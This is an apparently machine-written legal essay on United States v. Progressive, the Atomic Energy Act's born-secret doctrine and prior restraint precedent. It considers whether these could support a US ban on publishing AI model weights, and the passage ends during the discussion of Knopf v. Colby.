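# United States v. Progressive and the born-secret doctrine as precedent for banning the publication of AI model weights

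## The secrecy statute, the rule against prior restraint, and model weights

In *United States v. Progressive* (1979), the federal government sued to stop The Progressive, a political magazine, from printing an article on how hydrogen bombs work. Judge Robert Warren of the federal district court in Wisconsin granted a preliminary injunction, which barred publication until the court decided the case. Six months later other people published the same ideas, the government dropped the suit, and no higher court ever ruled on it. Warren's order rested on the Atomic Energy Act, which makes information about nuclear weapons secret from the moment anyone creates it, even someone who has never worked for the government or seen a government document. Lawyers call such information born secret.

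The case matters to AI policy because some developers publish their models' weights, the learned numbers that let anyone with the right software and enough computing power run a model. If a model could help people do grave harm, publishing its weights would make that help available to anyone able to run it. The question is whether the *Progressive* ruling and the statute behind it would support a US ban on publishing the weights of dangerous models.

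### The Atomic Energy Acts of 1946 and 1954

Quist's *Security Classification of Information*, a history of the American system, traces nuclear secrecy in the United States to February 1939, when Leo Szilard, a physicist then at Columbia University, started asking colleagues in the United States, England and France to hold back papers on uranium fission. The effort failed at first, but by June 1940 a committee under the physicist Gregory Breit was screening papers before journals printed them, without a government order. One paper that the Americans held back reported that graphite would work well in a nuclear reactor. German scientists made similar measurements, got them wrong, and spent the rest of the war trying to obtain enough heavy water instead. Quist thinks the German program might have gone quite differently if they had seen the American result.

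After the war Congress had to decide how much of this secrecy to keep. Senator Brien McMahon's first draft, in December 1945, would have left basic science free and restricted only the related technical information, but nobody could find a workable line between the two. Members of Congress also doubted that the Espionage Act of 1917 was strong enough for the purpose, and in early 1946 news broke of Soviet spying on atomic work in the United States and Canada. Congress put nearly everything under control in the *Atomic Energy Act of 1946*, in a new category called restricted data.

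Congress replaced that law in 1954, and the 1954 Act, with amendments, is still in force. Section 2014(y), among the U.S. Code's *Definitions* for the Act, defines Restricted Data as "all data concerning" any of these subjects:

- the design, manufacture or utilization of atomic weapons;
- the production of special nuclear material, which chiefly means plutonium and enriched uranium;
- the use of special nuclear material in the production of energy.

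The one exception is for data that the government has declassified or removed from the category.

The definition depends only on subject matter, not on who produced the data or whether it would be of any real use to an enemy. Congress also defined "design" to include research and development data, and "research and development" to include theoretical analysis, so a page of calculations can qualify. Quist, who uses the term "born classified", points out that information enters the category without any action by officials, whose power is to remove it from the category. A private person may legally create Restricted Data, but may not then pass it to anyone who lacks authorization, and could even lose the right to keep it for lack of a security clearance.

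The criminal ban is section 2274, the U.S. Code's *Communication of Restricted Data* provision. It applies to anyone who has Restricted Data, "lawfully or unlawfully", and who communicates, transmits or discloses it to any person. There are two versions of the offence, which differ in the offender's state of mind:

- Under clause (a) the person acts with intent to injure the United States or to secure an advantage to any foreign nation. The penalty is imprisonment for life or for any term of years, or a fine of up to $100,000, or both a term of years and a fine.
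- Under clause (b) the person has only "reason to believe" that someone will use the data for one of those ends. The penalty is up to ten years in prison, a fine of up to $50,000, or both.

The 1946 Act distinguished the same two states of mind. It allowed the death penalty for the intentional offence if the offender meant to injure the United States and the jury recommended death. Congress removed that penalty in 1969. The fine under clause (b) was still $10,000 when the Progressive case went to court.

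Clause (b) is the relevant one for a magazine or an AI developer with no wish to harm anybody. Under that clause, the reason-to-believe requirement separates a crime from an ordinary article about physics. An advantage to *any* foreign nation is enough, which on its face includes allies. But the speaker must have reason to believe that the data "will be utilized" in the harmful way, while the comparable passage of the Espionage Act, the general law on defense secrets, requires only that information "could be used" to do harm. Read literally, a prosecutor must therefore prove more under the atomic statute on this point. Section 2274 does not contain the word "publish", which leaves room to argue about whether a magazine article counts as communication or disclosure.

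A separate provision of the U.S. Code, section 2280, lets the government act before a disclosure happens. If the Atomic Energy Commission judged that someone was about to violate the Act, the Attorney General could ask a court for an order to prevent it, and the court "may" grant a temporary or permanent injunction. (The Department of Energy and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission have since divided the Commission's work.) Congress had put a similar power in the 1946 Act, which created the Commission. Section 2280 covers every kind of violation, including unlicensed reactors and forbidden articles, and its text does not specifically mention speech or the press.

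Section 2162, which follows the U.S. Code's *Policy of Commission* section, governs how data leaves the category. Officials must keep all Restricted Data under continuous review and declassify any that can be published "without undue risk to the common defense and security". For data mainly about the military use of weapons, the Department of Defense must agree, and the President settles any disagreement. The two agencies can also move such data into the ordinary system for defense secrets, where it is called Formerly Restricted Data.

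The 1954 Act made only small changes to the definition. Congress added the word "design" and updated some terms, but the information stayed born secret. The Act did more to loosen the test for release. Under the 1946 Act, the Commission could release only data whose publication would not "adversely" affect security, which Quist calls a severe test. The 1954 Act's "undue risk" standard leaves more room for judgment. Congress wanted American companies to build power reactors, and President Eisenhower wanted to share civilian technology with friendly countries. Neither could happen while almost everything was secret. The Act now combines a very broad category of secret information with a continuing duty to shrink it.

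Under ordinary classification, a document becomes Secret or Top Secret only if an official with the authority to classify it decides that it meets the criteria in a presidential executive order. The system normally covers information that the government owns or controls. Under the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Violations* rule, a court can enjoin a breach of the Atomic Energy Act, whereas the executive order and its sanctions protect ordinary national security information.

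The government has seldom had to test its power over private information, because people have usually done as it asked. In March 1950 the Commission objected to an article by the physicist Hans Bethe on the hydrogen bomb in Scientific American. The magazine cut several sentences and destroyed 3,000 printed copies. In the 1960s four companies stopped private research on gas centrifuges, machines for enriching uranium, at the Commission's request. Quist counts The Progressive as the only private party that refused and ended up in court. In 1998 the Department of Energy adopted a rule that only the Secretary or Deputy Secretary can designate privately generated information as Restricted Data, personally and in writing. The Secretary first did so in June 2001, for a laser method of separating isotopes. The rule is a sensible safeguard, but it fits awkwardly with the statute, which was supposed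 to make such information secret already.

### Prior restraint in the Supreme Court

The First Amendment forbids laws "abridging the freedom of speech, or of the press". Courts have never treated that as absolute, but they distinguish sharply between punishing a publisher afterwards and forbidding publication in advance through an order or rule, which is called a prior restraint. Under a prior restraint, the public never sees the material and so cannot judge whether the government was right. The procedure also differs, because the government must normally convince a jury to punish a publisher, while someone who defies an injunction faces contempt of court.

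The leading case on prior restraint is *Near v. Minnesota*. Jay Near edited the Saturday Press, a muckraking Minneapolis newspaper, which in October 1927 attacked the city's police chief for keeping it off the newsstands. Middle Tennessee State University's *Near v. Minnesota (1931)* recounts that the county attorney went to court to shut the paper down. The Supreme Court ruled for Near, five to four according to Oregon State University's *Press Freedoms*, and Chief Justice Charles Evans Hughes said that preventing prior restraints was the chief purpose of the guarantee of press freedom.

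Hughes allowed for exceptions. In wartime, he wrote, nobody would question that a government might prevent publication of the "sailing dates of transports or the number and location of troops". Near's case did not involve troops, so the remark was dictum, a comment that was not needed to decide the case and does not bind later courts. Judges kept citing it anyway, and Warren relied on it in 1979.

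The Court returned to prior restraint in the Pentagon Papers case. In June 1971 the government sued to stop the New York Times and the Washington Post from publishing a classified 47-volume history of American decisions on Vietnam. The justices heard argument on June 26 and ruled 6–3 for the newspapers four days later.

In a one-page unsigned opinion in *New York Times Co. v. United States* (1971), the U.S. Supreme Court said that any prior restraint faces a "heavy presumption" that it is unconstitutional, that the government has a heavy burden to justify it, and that the government had not met that burden. The opinion gives no test for what would meet it. All nine justices also wrote separately and gave differing reasons.

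The words people usually quote come from Justice Potter Stewart's opinion. Stewart thought the executive was right to want some of the documents kept secret, but he could not say that disclosure of any of them would "surely result in direct, immediate, and irreparable damage to our Nation or its people", so the newspapers had to win. Some later papers credit this test to the whole Court, but only Justice Byron White joined the opinion. Warren correctly attributed the test to "two Justices" in his 1979 ruling in *United States v. Progressive, Inc* for the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Wisconsin.

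Stewart's test is still a good guide to how the Court was thinking in 1971, though it isn't a holding. Justices Hugo Black and William Douglas would have allowed the government no restraint on the press in these circumstances, and Justice William Brennan's standard was at least as strict as Stewart's. Five justices would therefore have rejected an injunction that failed Stewart's test and had no statute behind it.

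Brennan wanted proof that publication "must inevitably, directly, and immediately" cause something comparable to endangering a troopship already at sea. He applied this standard even to temporary orders, and thought every restraint in the case had violated the First Amendment, including the short ones meant to give judges time to read. On that view, a preliminary injunction like Warren's must meet the same standard as a permanent one. But Brennan also suggested, without committing himself, that modern weapons might justify suppressing information in peacetime if its release would "set in motion a nuclear holocaust".

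### The missing statute

The government's weakest point in 1971 was that no act of Congress authorized the injunctions it wanted. Its lawyers relied on the President's inherent powers over defense and foreign affairs. White agreed that publication would do substantial damage but still voted against the government, "at least in the absence of express and appropriately limited congressional authorization." He was willing to see newspapers prosecuted after publication under existing criminal laws. Justice Thurgood Marshall decided the whole case on the lack of authorization. Congress had refused in 1917 to let the President ban the publication of defense information by proclamation, and in 1957 it had rejected a proposal to make it a crime for anyone to disclose secret documents. Marshall thought the Court should not supply a law that Congress had turned down.

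Congress had already passed a statute of roughly this kind for nuclear information, the Atomic Energy Act, but Marshall was the only one of the six justices in the majority to cite it. His footnote listing laws against the release of sensitive information describes Restricted Data and quotes both clauses of section 2274. It does not mention section 2280, which is a little surprising because it does mention an injunction power in a different law, on sketching military installations. White reviewed the espionage laws and concluded that Congress had "not, however, authorized the injunctive remedy against threatened publication". That was a fair description of the statutes he reviewed, but if section 2280 applies to publication, it was not true of nuclear secrets.

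The 1971 opinions leave open whether a statute could justify an injunction against publication. Stewart, White and Marshall all gave weight to the lack of a law, and the three dissenters would have kept the restraints in place without one, so six justices did not rule out an injunction backed by a statute. But none of the three in the majority said that a statute would be enough. U.S. Supreme Court precedent on the point amounts to Stewart's remark that, if Congress passed a specific law authorizing civil proceedings, the courts would have to decide whether that law was constitutional. It would also be hard to fit a provision like section 2280 within White's phrase "express and appropriately limited", because the section covers all violations of a long statute and never refers to publishing.

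### Model weights and open release

A trained AI model of the current kind is mostly a very long list of numbers, called weights. Training starts with more or less arbitrary values and adjusts them gradually as the system processes an enormous quantity of text or other data. A single weight means almost nothing to a person looking at it, but together the weights hold what the model has learned. The software needed to run them is short by comparison. A model with 70 billion weights, at two bytes each, takes up about 140 gigabytes, which fits on a portable drive.

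A developer can keep a model's weights on its own servers and let customers send in questions. It can then refuse requests, keep records, close accounts, or withdraw the model if it turns out to be dangerous. If the developer instead lets anyone download the weights, the model is called open-weight, and those controls no longer apply to anyone who has a copy. Users with enough computing power can run the model on their own machines, where the developer can't see what they do with it. They can also train it further on material they choose, usually for a tiny fraction of the original cost, and this can remove the training that made the model decline harmful requests. Researchers and small companies like open-weight models for much the same reasons: they can inspect and adapt them, and use them on private data without sending it to anyone.

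Publishing weights is, for practical purposes, permanent. The developer can take down the download page but cannot delete the copies others have already made, which are as good as the original. A court order binds only the parties and those acting with them, so it would do little to stop an unknown person in another country from sharing a copy. Punishing the developer afterwards might deter the next one, but it would not get the weights back. People who want to control dangerous weights therefore tend to look for a rule that applies before release. If weights count as speech, which lawyers dispute, such a rule would be subject to the law of prior restraint.

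## Why the judge stopped the article

The Progressive, a monthly magazine from Madison, Wisconsin, had a circulation of about 40,000 and had long opposed the nuclear arms race. In 1978 its editor, Erwin Knoll, and its managing editor, Samuel Day, asked freelance writer Howard Morland for an article on government secrecy. Morland was an unlikely person to work out how a hydrogen bomb operates, since he had taken only a few undergraduate science courses. He had served in the air force and worked as a commercial pilot and a carpenter.

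*Born Secret* (DeVolpi, Marsh and colleagues, 1981) describes six months of research in which Morland read public documents, questioned scientists and officials, and toured weapons plants on visits arranged by the Department of Energy. Four physicists at Argonne National Laboratory wrote the book. They had commented on a draft for the magazine and later gave evidence against the injunction, so the book is not neutral, but it quotes the court papers at length. In *The Holocaust Bomb* (1999), Morland recalls collecting encyclopedia articles on the hydrogen bomb and noticing that they disagreed. Two were by Edward Teller and Hans Bethe, physicists who had worked on the original American design. Morland wanted to show that a reporter could find the country's most famous secret in public sources. If so, he thought, secrecy did more to keep Americans out of the debate about nuclear weapons than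 to keep other governments from building them.

### From the draft to the injunction

The Department of Energy first heard of the article from George Rathjens, a political scientist at MIT who had obtained a draft. Rathjens phoned the magazine and urged the editors not to print it. When they refused, he gave the draft to the Department and told the editors he had done so.

The editors then submitted the article themselves. The U.S. District Court for the Western District of Wisconsin found that a copy reached the Department's offices in Germantown, Maryland, on February 27, 1979, with a letter from Day asking officials to check the article's technical accuracy. Day wrote that the article contained technical information on the design and manufacture of hydrogen weapons.

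Two officials read the article and concluded that a significant portion of it was Restricted Data. On March 1 the Department's general counsel phoned Knoll and Day and asked them not to publish. The next day Duane Sewell, an assistant secretary of energy, met the magazine's staff and told them the Department did not want to stop the whole article and would help them rewrite the secret parts so that it could appear. The government's proposed deletions came to about 20 percent of the text. On March 7 the magazine's lawyer replied that it would publish unless the government promptly got a restraining order, and the government sued the next day.

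James Doyle, the federal judge who would have heard the case in Madison, disqualified himself, and it went to Warren in Milwaukee. On March 9 Warren heard both sides and issued a temporary restraining order, which barred publication until a fuller hearing. He said he would want to think "a long hard time" before giving the hydrogen bomb to Idi Amin, then the dictator of Uganda, and that he could find no real harm to the magazine in a mere delay. According to Morland, Warren had not yet read the article.

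Both sides asked for more time, so the next hearing moved from March 16 to March 26. That day Warren granted the preliminary injunction and issued a memorandum giving his reasons. His 21 formal findings of fact and seven conclusions of law are dated March 28.

To get the injunction, the government had to show that it was reasonably likely to win the case and that it would suffer irreparable harm in the meantime. Warren also had to weigh the possible harm to each side and the public interest. None of this required final proof, which is one reason so many of his findings concern what the article "could" do.

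### The affidavits

Warren decided the matter from affidavits, or sworn written statements, filed by both sides. No witness faced cross-examination. The government's affidavits included ones from the secretaries of state, defense and energy and the directors of the two main weapons laboratories. The cabinet members added less than their titles suggest. Excerpts printed in the magazine's May 1979 issue, under the title *The United States vs. The Progressive*, show that Cyrus Vance, the secretary of state, based his opinion on the other affidavits. He predicted that publication would substantially increase the *risk* of other countries getting hydrogen bombs, or getting them sooner.

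The technical case came mostly from physicists. Jack Rosengren, a weapons physicist who consulted for the government, swore that no public source correctly described the type of design used in American weapons, and that Morland's article went far beyond any earlier publication. Warren's finding on this point settled the main factual dispute, and DeVolpi and colleagues point out that it essentially quotes Rosengren. Judges often borrow wording from the side that wins.

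Warren was most impressed by Bethe, a Nobel laureate who had led the theoretical work on the fission bomb during the war and chaired a panel on foreign nuclear weapons. Bethe swore that sizable portions of the article should be classified, that its design concepts did not appear in the public literature, and that publication would "substantially hasten" other countries' hydrogen bomb programs. His position was slightly awkward because the defense's public sources included his own Scientific American article, the one the government had objected to in 1950.

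The defense also had a weapons designer, Ray Kidder, who had spent 22 years at the Livermore laboratory. Kidder swore that Rosengren's affidavit was misleading and partly wrong. He also swore that any details in the article nobody could deduce from public sources would not significantly affect national security. Hugh DeWitt, another Livermore physicist, thought the article would save a foreign weapons group only a few days, according to the FAS Public Interest Report's *Is the H-Bomb Secret Out?* (1979). Theodore Postol, one of the Argonne physicists, swore that any competent physicist who saw a diagram in Teller's encyclopedia article could reach Morland's conclusions within hours.

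Some of the other defense evidence was weaker. Five physicists swore that the basic concepts were widely known, but none of them could legally read the article. The Justice Department had refused security clearances to three of them, and the other two rejected clearances on principle. Kosta Tsipis, a physicist at MIT, thought the article contained nowhere near enough information to build a bomb, but conceded that it could help a country build one sooner. The government used that concession in a secret brief.

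The government also filed secret affidavits. In one, Rosengren and a colleague, William Grayson, charged that Morland must have had a great deal of guidance from somebody with access to classified designs. Morland denied this without having seen the affidavit. DeVolpi and colleagues believe the charge had a strong effect on Warren. They later examined the government's analysis and could find no justification for the charge, and the government never prosecuted anyone.

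Eminent physicists were contradicting each other, so the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), which filed a friend-of-the-court brief, asked Warren to appoint a panel of independent experts. The government objected that the main dispute was about judgment rather than fact. Warren refused because he thought a panel would only produce more opinions. After the hearing, the Federation of American Scientists, founded by atomic scientists in 1946, made a more modest suggestion that the scientists on the two sides, who had hardly spoken to one another, meet and write down where they agreed and disagreed.

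Warren's refusal was probably a mistake. A few physicists with clearances could have largely settled whether an idea was already in print. How much time the article would save a foreign program is harder to determine, but they could at least have explained why one expert estimated days and another much longer.

### How public facts became a secret

The defense said the article contained only what any diligent person could find. The government replied that it could classify even information from public sources if someone had "drawn together, synthesized and collated" it into something that would do immediate, direct and irreparable harm.

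Warren largely agreed. In his March opinion, he first found that the article contained concepts vital to the hydrogen bomb that were not in public sources. The government had said there were three. In an appendix to a June 1979 order, since declassified, Warren named them as separate stages, radiation coupling and compression, and accepted that there had been public information on possibly two of them. So the article may have contained only one concept that was not public, along with Morland's way of combining all three.

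Warren's second step was to give weight to the work of combining facts. He wrote that an author needs expertise to recognize which facts are relevant, and has to ask the right questions or make the right guesses. His example was G. I. Taylor, a physicist who calculated the power of the first nuclear explosion from a photograph in Life magazine. The example doesn't help the government much, because it shows that a capable scientist can get a secret out of material that huge numbers of people have already seen. The defense was making roughly the same argument about foreign weapons programs.

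The defense had a precedent on its side, though under a different law. In *United States v. Heine*, an Espionage Act case, Judge Learned Hand wrote that once information is public, a foreign government gains no forbidden "advantage" when someone condenses and rearranges it. Goodale (1979), in *'Born Classified'*, a column that appeared three days before the hearing, made a broader objection: every invention is a combination of facts in the public domain. If combining them is enough to create a secret, the government can lay claim to any new idea about atomic weapons, whoever has it. (James Goodale was a lawyer and an executive vice president of the New York Times Company, so he had an interest in the outcome.)

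Goodale is right that the government's argument has no obvious stopping point, but a good synthesis can be much more useful than its sources, and how much more depends on the reader. Bethe and Kidder argued about this in letters they began exchanging in April, too late to influence the injunction. Morland published the letters in *The 1979 Bethe - Kidder Correspondence* (2002). Kidder sent Bethe several published articles, mostly on fusion research, that he thought revealed the central principle. Bethe answered that a foreigner who put two of them together might work out the idea, but would have to be "very astute", and he stood by his affidavit.

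Kidder replied that a foreign group searching the literature systematically was certain to find the articles and, once it had them together, to deduce the secret. Bethe agreed that their disagreement arose because Kidder was considering the articles together while Bethe was considering them one at a time. Kidder later came to believe that Bethe had conceded the point in the last letter.

Kidder's argument seems stronger for a determined weapons program, which would start by reading the literature. Bethe was more worried about countries like South Africa and Argentina, which had competent scientists but might not get the main idea on their own, and might be tempted by an easy route. His argument is more plausible for them, but it concerns temptation and convenience, and does not show that the information was secret.

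### How much the article would help

Warren wrote that the article "could possibly" give a medium-size nation enough information to develop a hydrogen bomb faster, by steering it away from blind alleys. He did not think the article was a set of instructions, because building a bomb also requires a large industrial base and a group of imaginative scientists. But he thought that once a country has the basic concepts, the rest may easily follow. He mentioned French physicists of the late 1930s who had left an elementary point out of their work on chain reactions, an omission that no nuclear physicist noticed for about a year.

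The defense argued that other countries would eventually get the bomb. Warren answered that timing can be very important, and pointed out that Germany's V-1 and V-2 weapons came too late to change the outcome of the Second World War. He had been a soldier in that war, and at the March 9 hearing he had wondered aloud what would have happened to him if the V-2 had arrived a little earlier.

This argument is reasonable, because a few more years before another country built a hydrogen bomb would be valuable even if the secret could not last. But Warren never found how long the injunction would delay this. He found only that publication "could materially reduce" the time certain countries would need. According to one of the government's affidavits, the countries that already had hydrogen bombs had taken between two and nine years to get there from a fission bomb. Warren's opinion does not estimate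 how much of that time the article would save.

Warren also thought that the information could not be very easy to obtain, because only five countries had the hydrogen bomb some 26 years after the first American test. That doesn't follow, because by his own account the bomb takes an industrial effort that few countries could manage, and some of those that could had no wish to try. Bethe told Kidder that West Germany and Japan might well discover the principle, but had clearly decided against building even ordinary atomic bombs.

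### What the public needed to know

Knoll told the court that publication would benefit the United States by showing that its security did not depend on a system of secrecy. Warren called the magazine's crusade laudable, but could find "no plausible reason" why the public needed technical details about hydrogen bombs to debate nuclear policy. (In its brief, the Federation of American Scientists had used almost the same words about supporters of a nuclear test ban.) Warren also thought that publication would hurt the magazine's cause of stopping the spread of nuclear weapons.

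Morland had explained in his affidavit why he wanted to include the technical details. His thesis was that the great secret was easy to find, and the article's value depended on whether he had found it. Without the details, readers would have had to take his word for it. Warren did not answer this argument, which is fairly strong. But DeVolpi and colleagues, who reviewed the draft in February, before the lawsuit, also thought Morland could make his case with much less specific material.

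The legal difficulty is that Warren judged the article by what its readers needed. On appeal, lawyers for Morland and the editors argued that the First Amendment does not let a court decide what a publication needs to print to advance its views, or weigh that need against the government's security claims. Requiring such a need would be strange for most journalism, since very few articles contain only what the public needs to know. Warren could reply that he was only asking how much the magazine would lose from the cuts, as courts ordinarily do when they balance harms before an injunction. But he also gave the lack of need as one reason the article fell within the exception to the rule against prior restraint, where it mattered much more because it helped determine whether he could stop publication at all.

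### The Pentagon Papers and the statute

The defense relied on the Pentagon Papers case, and Warren distinguished it on three grounds. The Vietnam study was historical, covering events between three and twenty years old. The government had given no convincing reason why publishing it would affect national security, apart from some embarrassment. Finally, this case involved a specific statute, which Warren called the "most vital" difference.

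The judge's first distinction, that the Pentagon Papers were historical, is fair, since the article concerned the design of weapons then in the American stockpile. His second, that the Supreme Court saw only a risk of embarrassment in publishing the Papers, is inaccurate. The Court's unsigned opinion did not mention embarrassment, and Justice White, who voted to allow publication, expected it to cause substantial damage.

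The third ground depends on whether the Atomic Energy Act covers publication. Warren said he was convinced that "communicates, transmits or discloses" includes printing something in a magazine, but gave no reasons. Goodale had doubted it because he thought the Act's drafters had probably copied the Espionage Act, in which case "communicates" should mean the same in both. Some sections of the Espionage Act mention publishing and others mention only communicating. In 1971 the trial judge in the New York Times case held that Congress had left publication out of the second group on purpose, and Justice Douglas agreed.

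Warren's reading is the more natural one, if only because printing something in 40,000 copies of a magazine would ordinarily count as disclosing it. But he treated the statute as the most vital difference between the two cases, so he should have explained why it applied.

Warren was just as brief on whether the Act was constitutional. The defense called it vague, meaning people could not tell what it prohibited, and overbroad, meaning it prohibited a great deal of constitutionally protected speech. Warren found that it was neither "as applied to this case". That makes sense as an answer to vagueness, because the Department had told the editors which passages it objected to, but it is a poor answer to overbreadth, which concerns everything else the law covers. For example, news organizations later asked the court whether anyone could safely describe the blast at Hiroshima, since the definition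 covers all data on the use of atomic weapons.

The Act's main protection against results like that is the reason-to-believe requirement, and Warren's reasoning on it is thin. The government claimed that its officials had given the editors this reason by telling them that the article contained Restricted Data. Knoll and Day swore that they had no reason to think anyone would use the article to injure the United States or help a foreign nation. Warren sided with the government in one sentence. In the next, he wrote that not all of the data was publicly available in the same fashion, so he seems to have inferred what the defendants had reason to believe largely from the article's contents.

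The defendants' denials could not settle the question, because the test is what a person has reason to believe, not what they actually believe. But if an article's content is enough to meet that test, the requirement protects no one who publishes important Restricted Data. The government's theory is worse, because it would let officials create one element of a crime by making a phone call. Morland thought the government included the accusation as a formality.

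Better evidence was available. Rathjens had warned the editors about the spread of nuclear weapons, and according to the FAS Public Interest Report, the government told the court that an early draft of the article contained an admission that it would help other nations build hydrogen bombs. Warren's opinion does not mention that draft, which would have supported a much stronger finding.

### The disparity of risk

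Warren thought some rights matter more than others, since nobody can enjoy freedom of speech without being alive. He wrote that most jurists would choose life over a free press if they had to. He was not sure the choice in front of him was so stark, so he turned to what he called the "disparity of risk".

The judge wrote that a mistake against the magazine would "seriously infringe cherished First Amendment rights", while a mistake against the government "could pave the way for thermonuclear annihilation for us all". Nobody can reverse a death, but people can recover from censorship by overthrowing a dictator, repealing a bad law or having a later court correct a judge's error.

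Warren was partly right, because a court can lift an injunction but cannot unpublish an article, though that would be true of much less dangerous information too. His mistake was to compare how bad the two possible errors would be without comparing how likely they were. The injunction was certain to restrict the magazine. For the article to lead to annihilation, a foreign government would have to learn something from it, have the industry and the will to build the bomb, and get it sooner as a result, and then somebody would have to start a nuclear war. If a harm is bad enough, even a one-in-a-million chance of it will outweigh a few months of silence at a small magazine, so on Warren's reasoning the government wins whenever it can describe some path to catastrophe. Justice Stewart's test rules out this reasoning because it requires the damage to be sure and immediate as well as very large.

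Warren also overstated how easily people can correct mistaken secrecy. They first have to notice the mistake, and Morland could not read the secret affidavits about his own article.

Warren applied the wartime exception from *Near v. Minnesota* (1931), which allowed the government to block publication of troop movements. He wrote that war had changed since then, with machines and bombs largely replacing foot soldiers, and that a nuclear war could begin without warning. He concluded that publishing technical information on the hydrogen bomb was analogous to publishing troop movements in wartime.

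The comparison between the article and a troopship's sailing date works for the scale of the harm, but not for its timing. An enemy who learns when a troopship sails can attack it that week without having to invent anything first. The United States was not at war in March 1979, and a country that learned something from Morland would still have needed years of work to build a bomb, even though a nuclear war could start in minutes.

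Warren did not take the injunction lightly. He called it, to his knowledge, the first prior restraint against a publication "in this fashion" in American history. Courts had restrained the press before. Minnesota's courts had shut down Jay Near's whole newspaper, and a court order silenced the New York Times on June 15, 1971, the date given in Today in Civil Liberties History's *The Secret That Exploded*. The Washington Post was also restrained that month. *Judge, in landmark decision, bars article on H-bomb*, a news report of March 28, left out Warren's qualification and wrongly called the injunction the first time that an American court had in effect censored the press. The First Amendment Encyclopedia's *United States v. Progressive Inc. (W.D. Wis.) (1979)* more carefully calls the case one of the few of its kind. Warren granted a preliminary injunction, whereas the trial judges in the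 Pentagon Papers case had refused to, and the newspapers had to wait only while the courts considered the matter.

### An injunction without the statute

Warren had called the statute the most vital difference between the two cases. But in conclusion of law 5, he held that the injunction would be warranted "even in the absence of statutory authorization", because of the likelihood of direct, immediate and irreparable injury to the nation and its people. He cited Stewart's opinion for this.

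Stewart had written that disclosure must "surely" result in direct, immediate and irreparable damage. Warren wrote instead of a "likelihood", which is a much lower standard. He claimed in his memorandum that the government had met Stewart's test, but he listed only the kinds of harm it required and left out the certainty. One of his findings of fact does state that publication "will result in" such damage. But that finding says the damage would come from speeding up other countries' weapons programs, and Warren had just found only that the article "could" do that.

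Justice Brennan had insisted in 1971 that even temporary orders must meet the full standard. Warren might still be defended on the ground that a preliminary injunction required only a likelihood of success, so he meant that the government would probably be able to prove sure and immediate harm at a trial, but conclusion 5 doesn't say that. Warren may have seen the problem himself. DeVolpi and colleagues quote revised findings from May 15 in which the same sentence omits the word "likelihood" and refers to the existence of direct, immediate and irreparable injury.

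If conclusion 5 were good law, a judge could stop a publication on national security grounds without any act of Congress, as long as the evidence showed that serious harm was likely. In 1971 the government asked the Supreme Court for an injunction without a statute authorizing it, and lost. Conclusion 5 is the most sweeping part of Warren's ruling and has the least support in the decisions he cited for it.

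### The Federation's warning and the offer of mediation

Warren was reluctant to issue the injunction. He expected the case to reach the Supreme Court, recalled the saying that bad cases make bad law, and noted that much of the press feared permanent damage to the First Amendment if the magazine persisted. He was therefore receptive to a brief from the Federation of American Scientists proposing that the two sides settle.

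The Federation was torn because it had often opposed excessive secrecy about American weapons but also wanted to keep the workings of nuclear weapons from as many countries as possible for as long as possible. Rathjens had recently been its chairman, though he took no part in the brief. Its director, Jeremy Stone, disclosed that Morland had come to his office for help during his research, and that Stone had turned him away because he saw no useful purpose in the project.

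In its brief, the Federation warned that similar disputes could arise over other technologies. It gave the example of recombinant DNA, a technique then only a few years old for joining genetic material from different organisms. The Federation wrote that such research might someday reveal means of destruction that nobody ought to publish, while also raising policy questions that badly needed public discussion. Warren repeated the warning in his memorandum with evident approval. He mentioned it only as a reason for the two sides to find a settlement that others could follow, and did not suggest that a court could restrain such research.

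Warren immediately offered the parties mediation. He would choose two senior weapons scientists and two media representatives from names the parties proposed, and find a respected lawyer or retired judge to chair the group. The five would have ten days to work on the disputed deletions. Warren adjourned until two o'clock to let each side consider the offer. The restraining order was due to expire at five, which was also the deadline for the magazine's May issue.

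The government accepted mediation and the magazine declined. The editors had little reason to agree, because Warren had said he would issue the injunction if either side refused to mediate or if mediation failed. The magazine could avoid it only by settling, which would almost certainly have meant cutting some of the article. Warren issued the injunction that day.

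## How the case ended and what authority it left

Warren meant the injunction to last until a trial, but the case never reached one. Over the next six months, hydrogen bomb information turned up in a public library, in newspapers and in letters to two senators. The government could not contain it and dropped the case in September.

### Secrets on the open shelves

Dimitri Rotow, a researcher for the ACLU, made the most damaging discovery in the library at Los Alamos, the weapons laboratory in New Mexico. Within half an hour he found UCRL-4725, a 1956 progress report on nuclear weapons that officials had declassified by mistake and put in the public section. They had done the same with UCRL-5280, a similar report from 1958. In June the government formally agreed with the defendants that UCRL-5280 "reveals in a thermonuclear weapons context the three concepts" it had called the essential secret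 of the hydrogen bomb.

Staff took both reports off the shelves once they discovered the error, but the defendants said the reports had been there for several years. Alexander DeVolpi, one of the Argonne physicists, had attended an unclassified meeting in the same building in December 1977 with many foreign scientists, as he and his colleagues recount. The library was one floor below the conference halls, nobody checked identification at the entrance, and a visitor could have copied a report unnoticed. DeVolpi considers it extremely likely that another country obtained UCRL-4725, which is plausible but unproven.

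Meanwhile, reporters were trying to work out the secret themselves. The Milwaukee Sentinel ran articles by Joe Manning on April 30 and May 1, and Fusion magazine printed related material.

On April 25 the four Argonne physicists wrote to Senator John Glenn, who chaired a subcommittee on nuclear proliferation. The First Amendment Encyclopedia describes their letter as a guide to published sources, but the physicists mainly objected to the government's affidavits. Morland's article was an outsider's reconstruction, and no reader could have known whether it was right until senior officials and weapons scientists swore in public that it was essentially correct. The physicists thought the government had given away more in these affidavits than Morland had in his article.

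They had a good point, and the government more or less conceded it in a later brief, acknowledging that the lawsuit itself confirmed that the information was accurate. Officials were also careless with the defense's papers. They removed the textbook page numbers from one of Theodore Postol's affidavits but left them in an identical list attached to another, so anyone who compared the two could see which pages mattered. A secrecy law is hard to enforce against people who work from public sources, because an official who objects to a passage also confirms that it is right.

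Glenn's staff took five or six weeks to send the letter to the Department of Energy, which classified it. The Daily Californian, a student newspaper at Berkeley, defied a government order and printed it. In all, seven college newspapers published the full text and told their readers that the government had classified it. Their combined circulation was 67,000, well above The Progressive's.

### What counts as public

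In May the defendants asked Warren to lift the injunction, arguing that the information was already public. He held a closed hearing on June 12 and denied the request on June 15. In his order for the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Wisconsin, he addressed the library reports and the press articles separately.

His authority on the reports was *Alfred A. Knopf v. Colby*, a 1975 decision of the federal appeals court for the Fourth Circuit. The case concerned a book co-written by Victor Marchetti, a former CIA officer who had signed an agreement to keep the agency's secrets. The court ruled that classified information stays out of the public domain until the government officially discloses it. It reasoned that readers distrust rumors and guesses in the press but will believe an official who is in a position to know.

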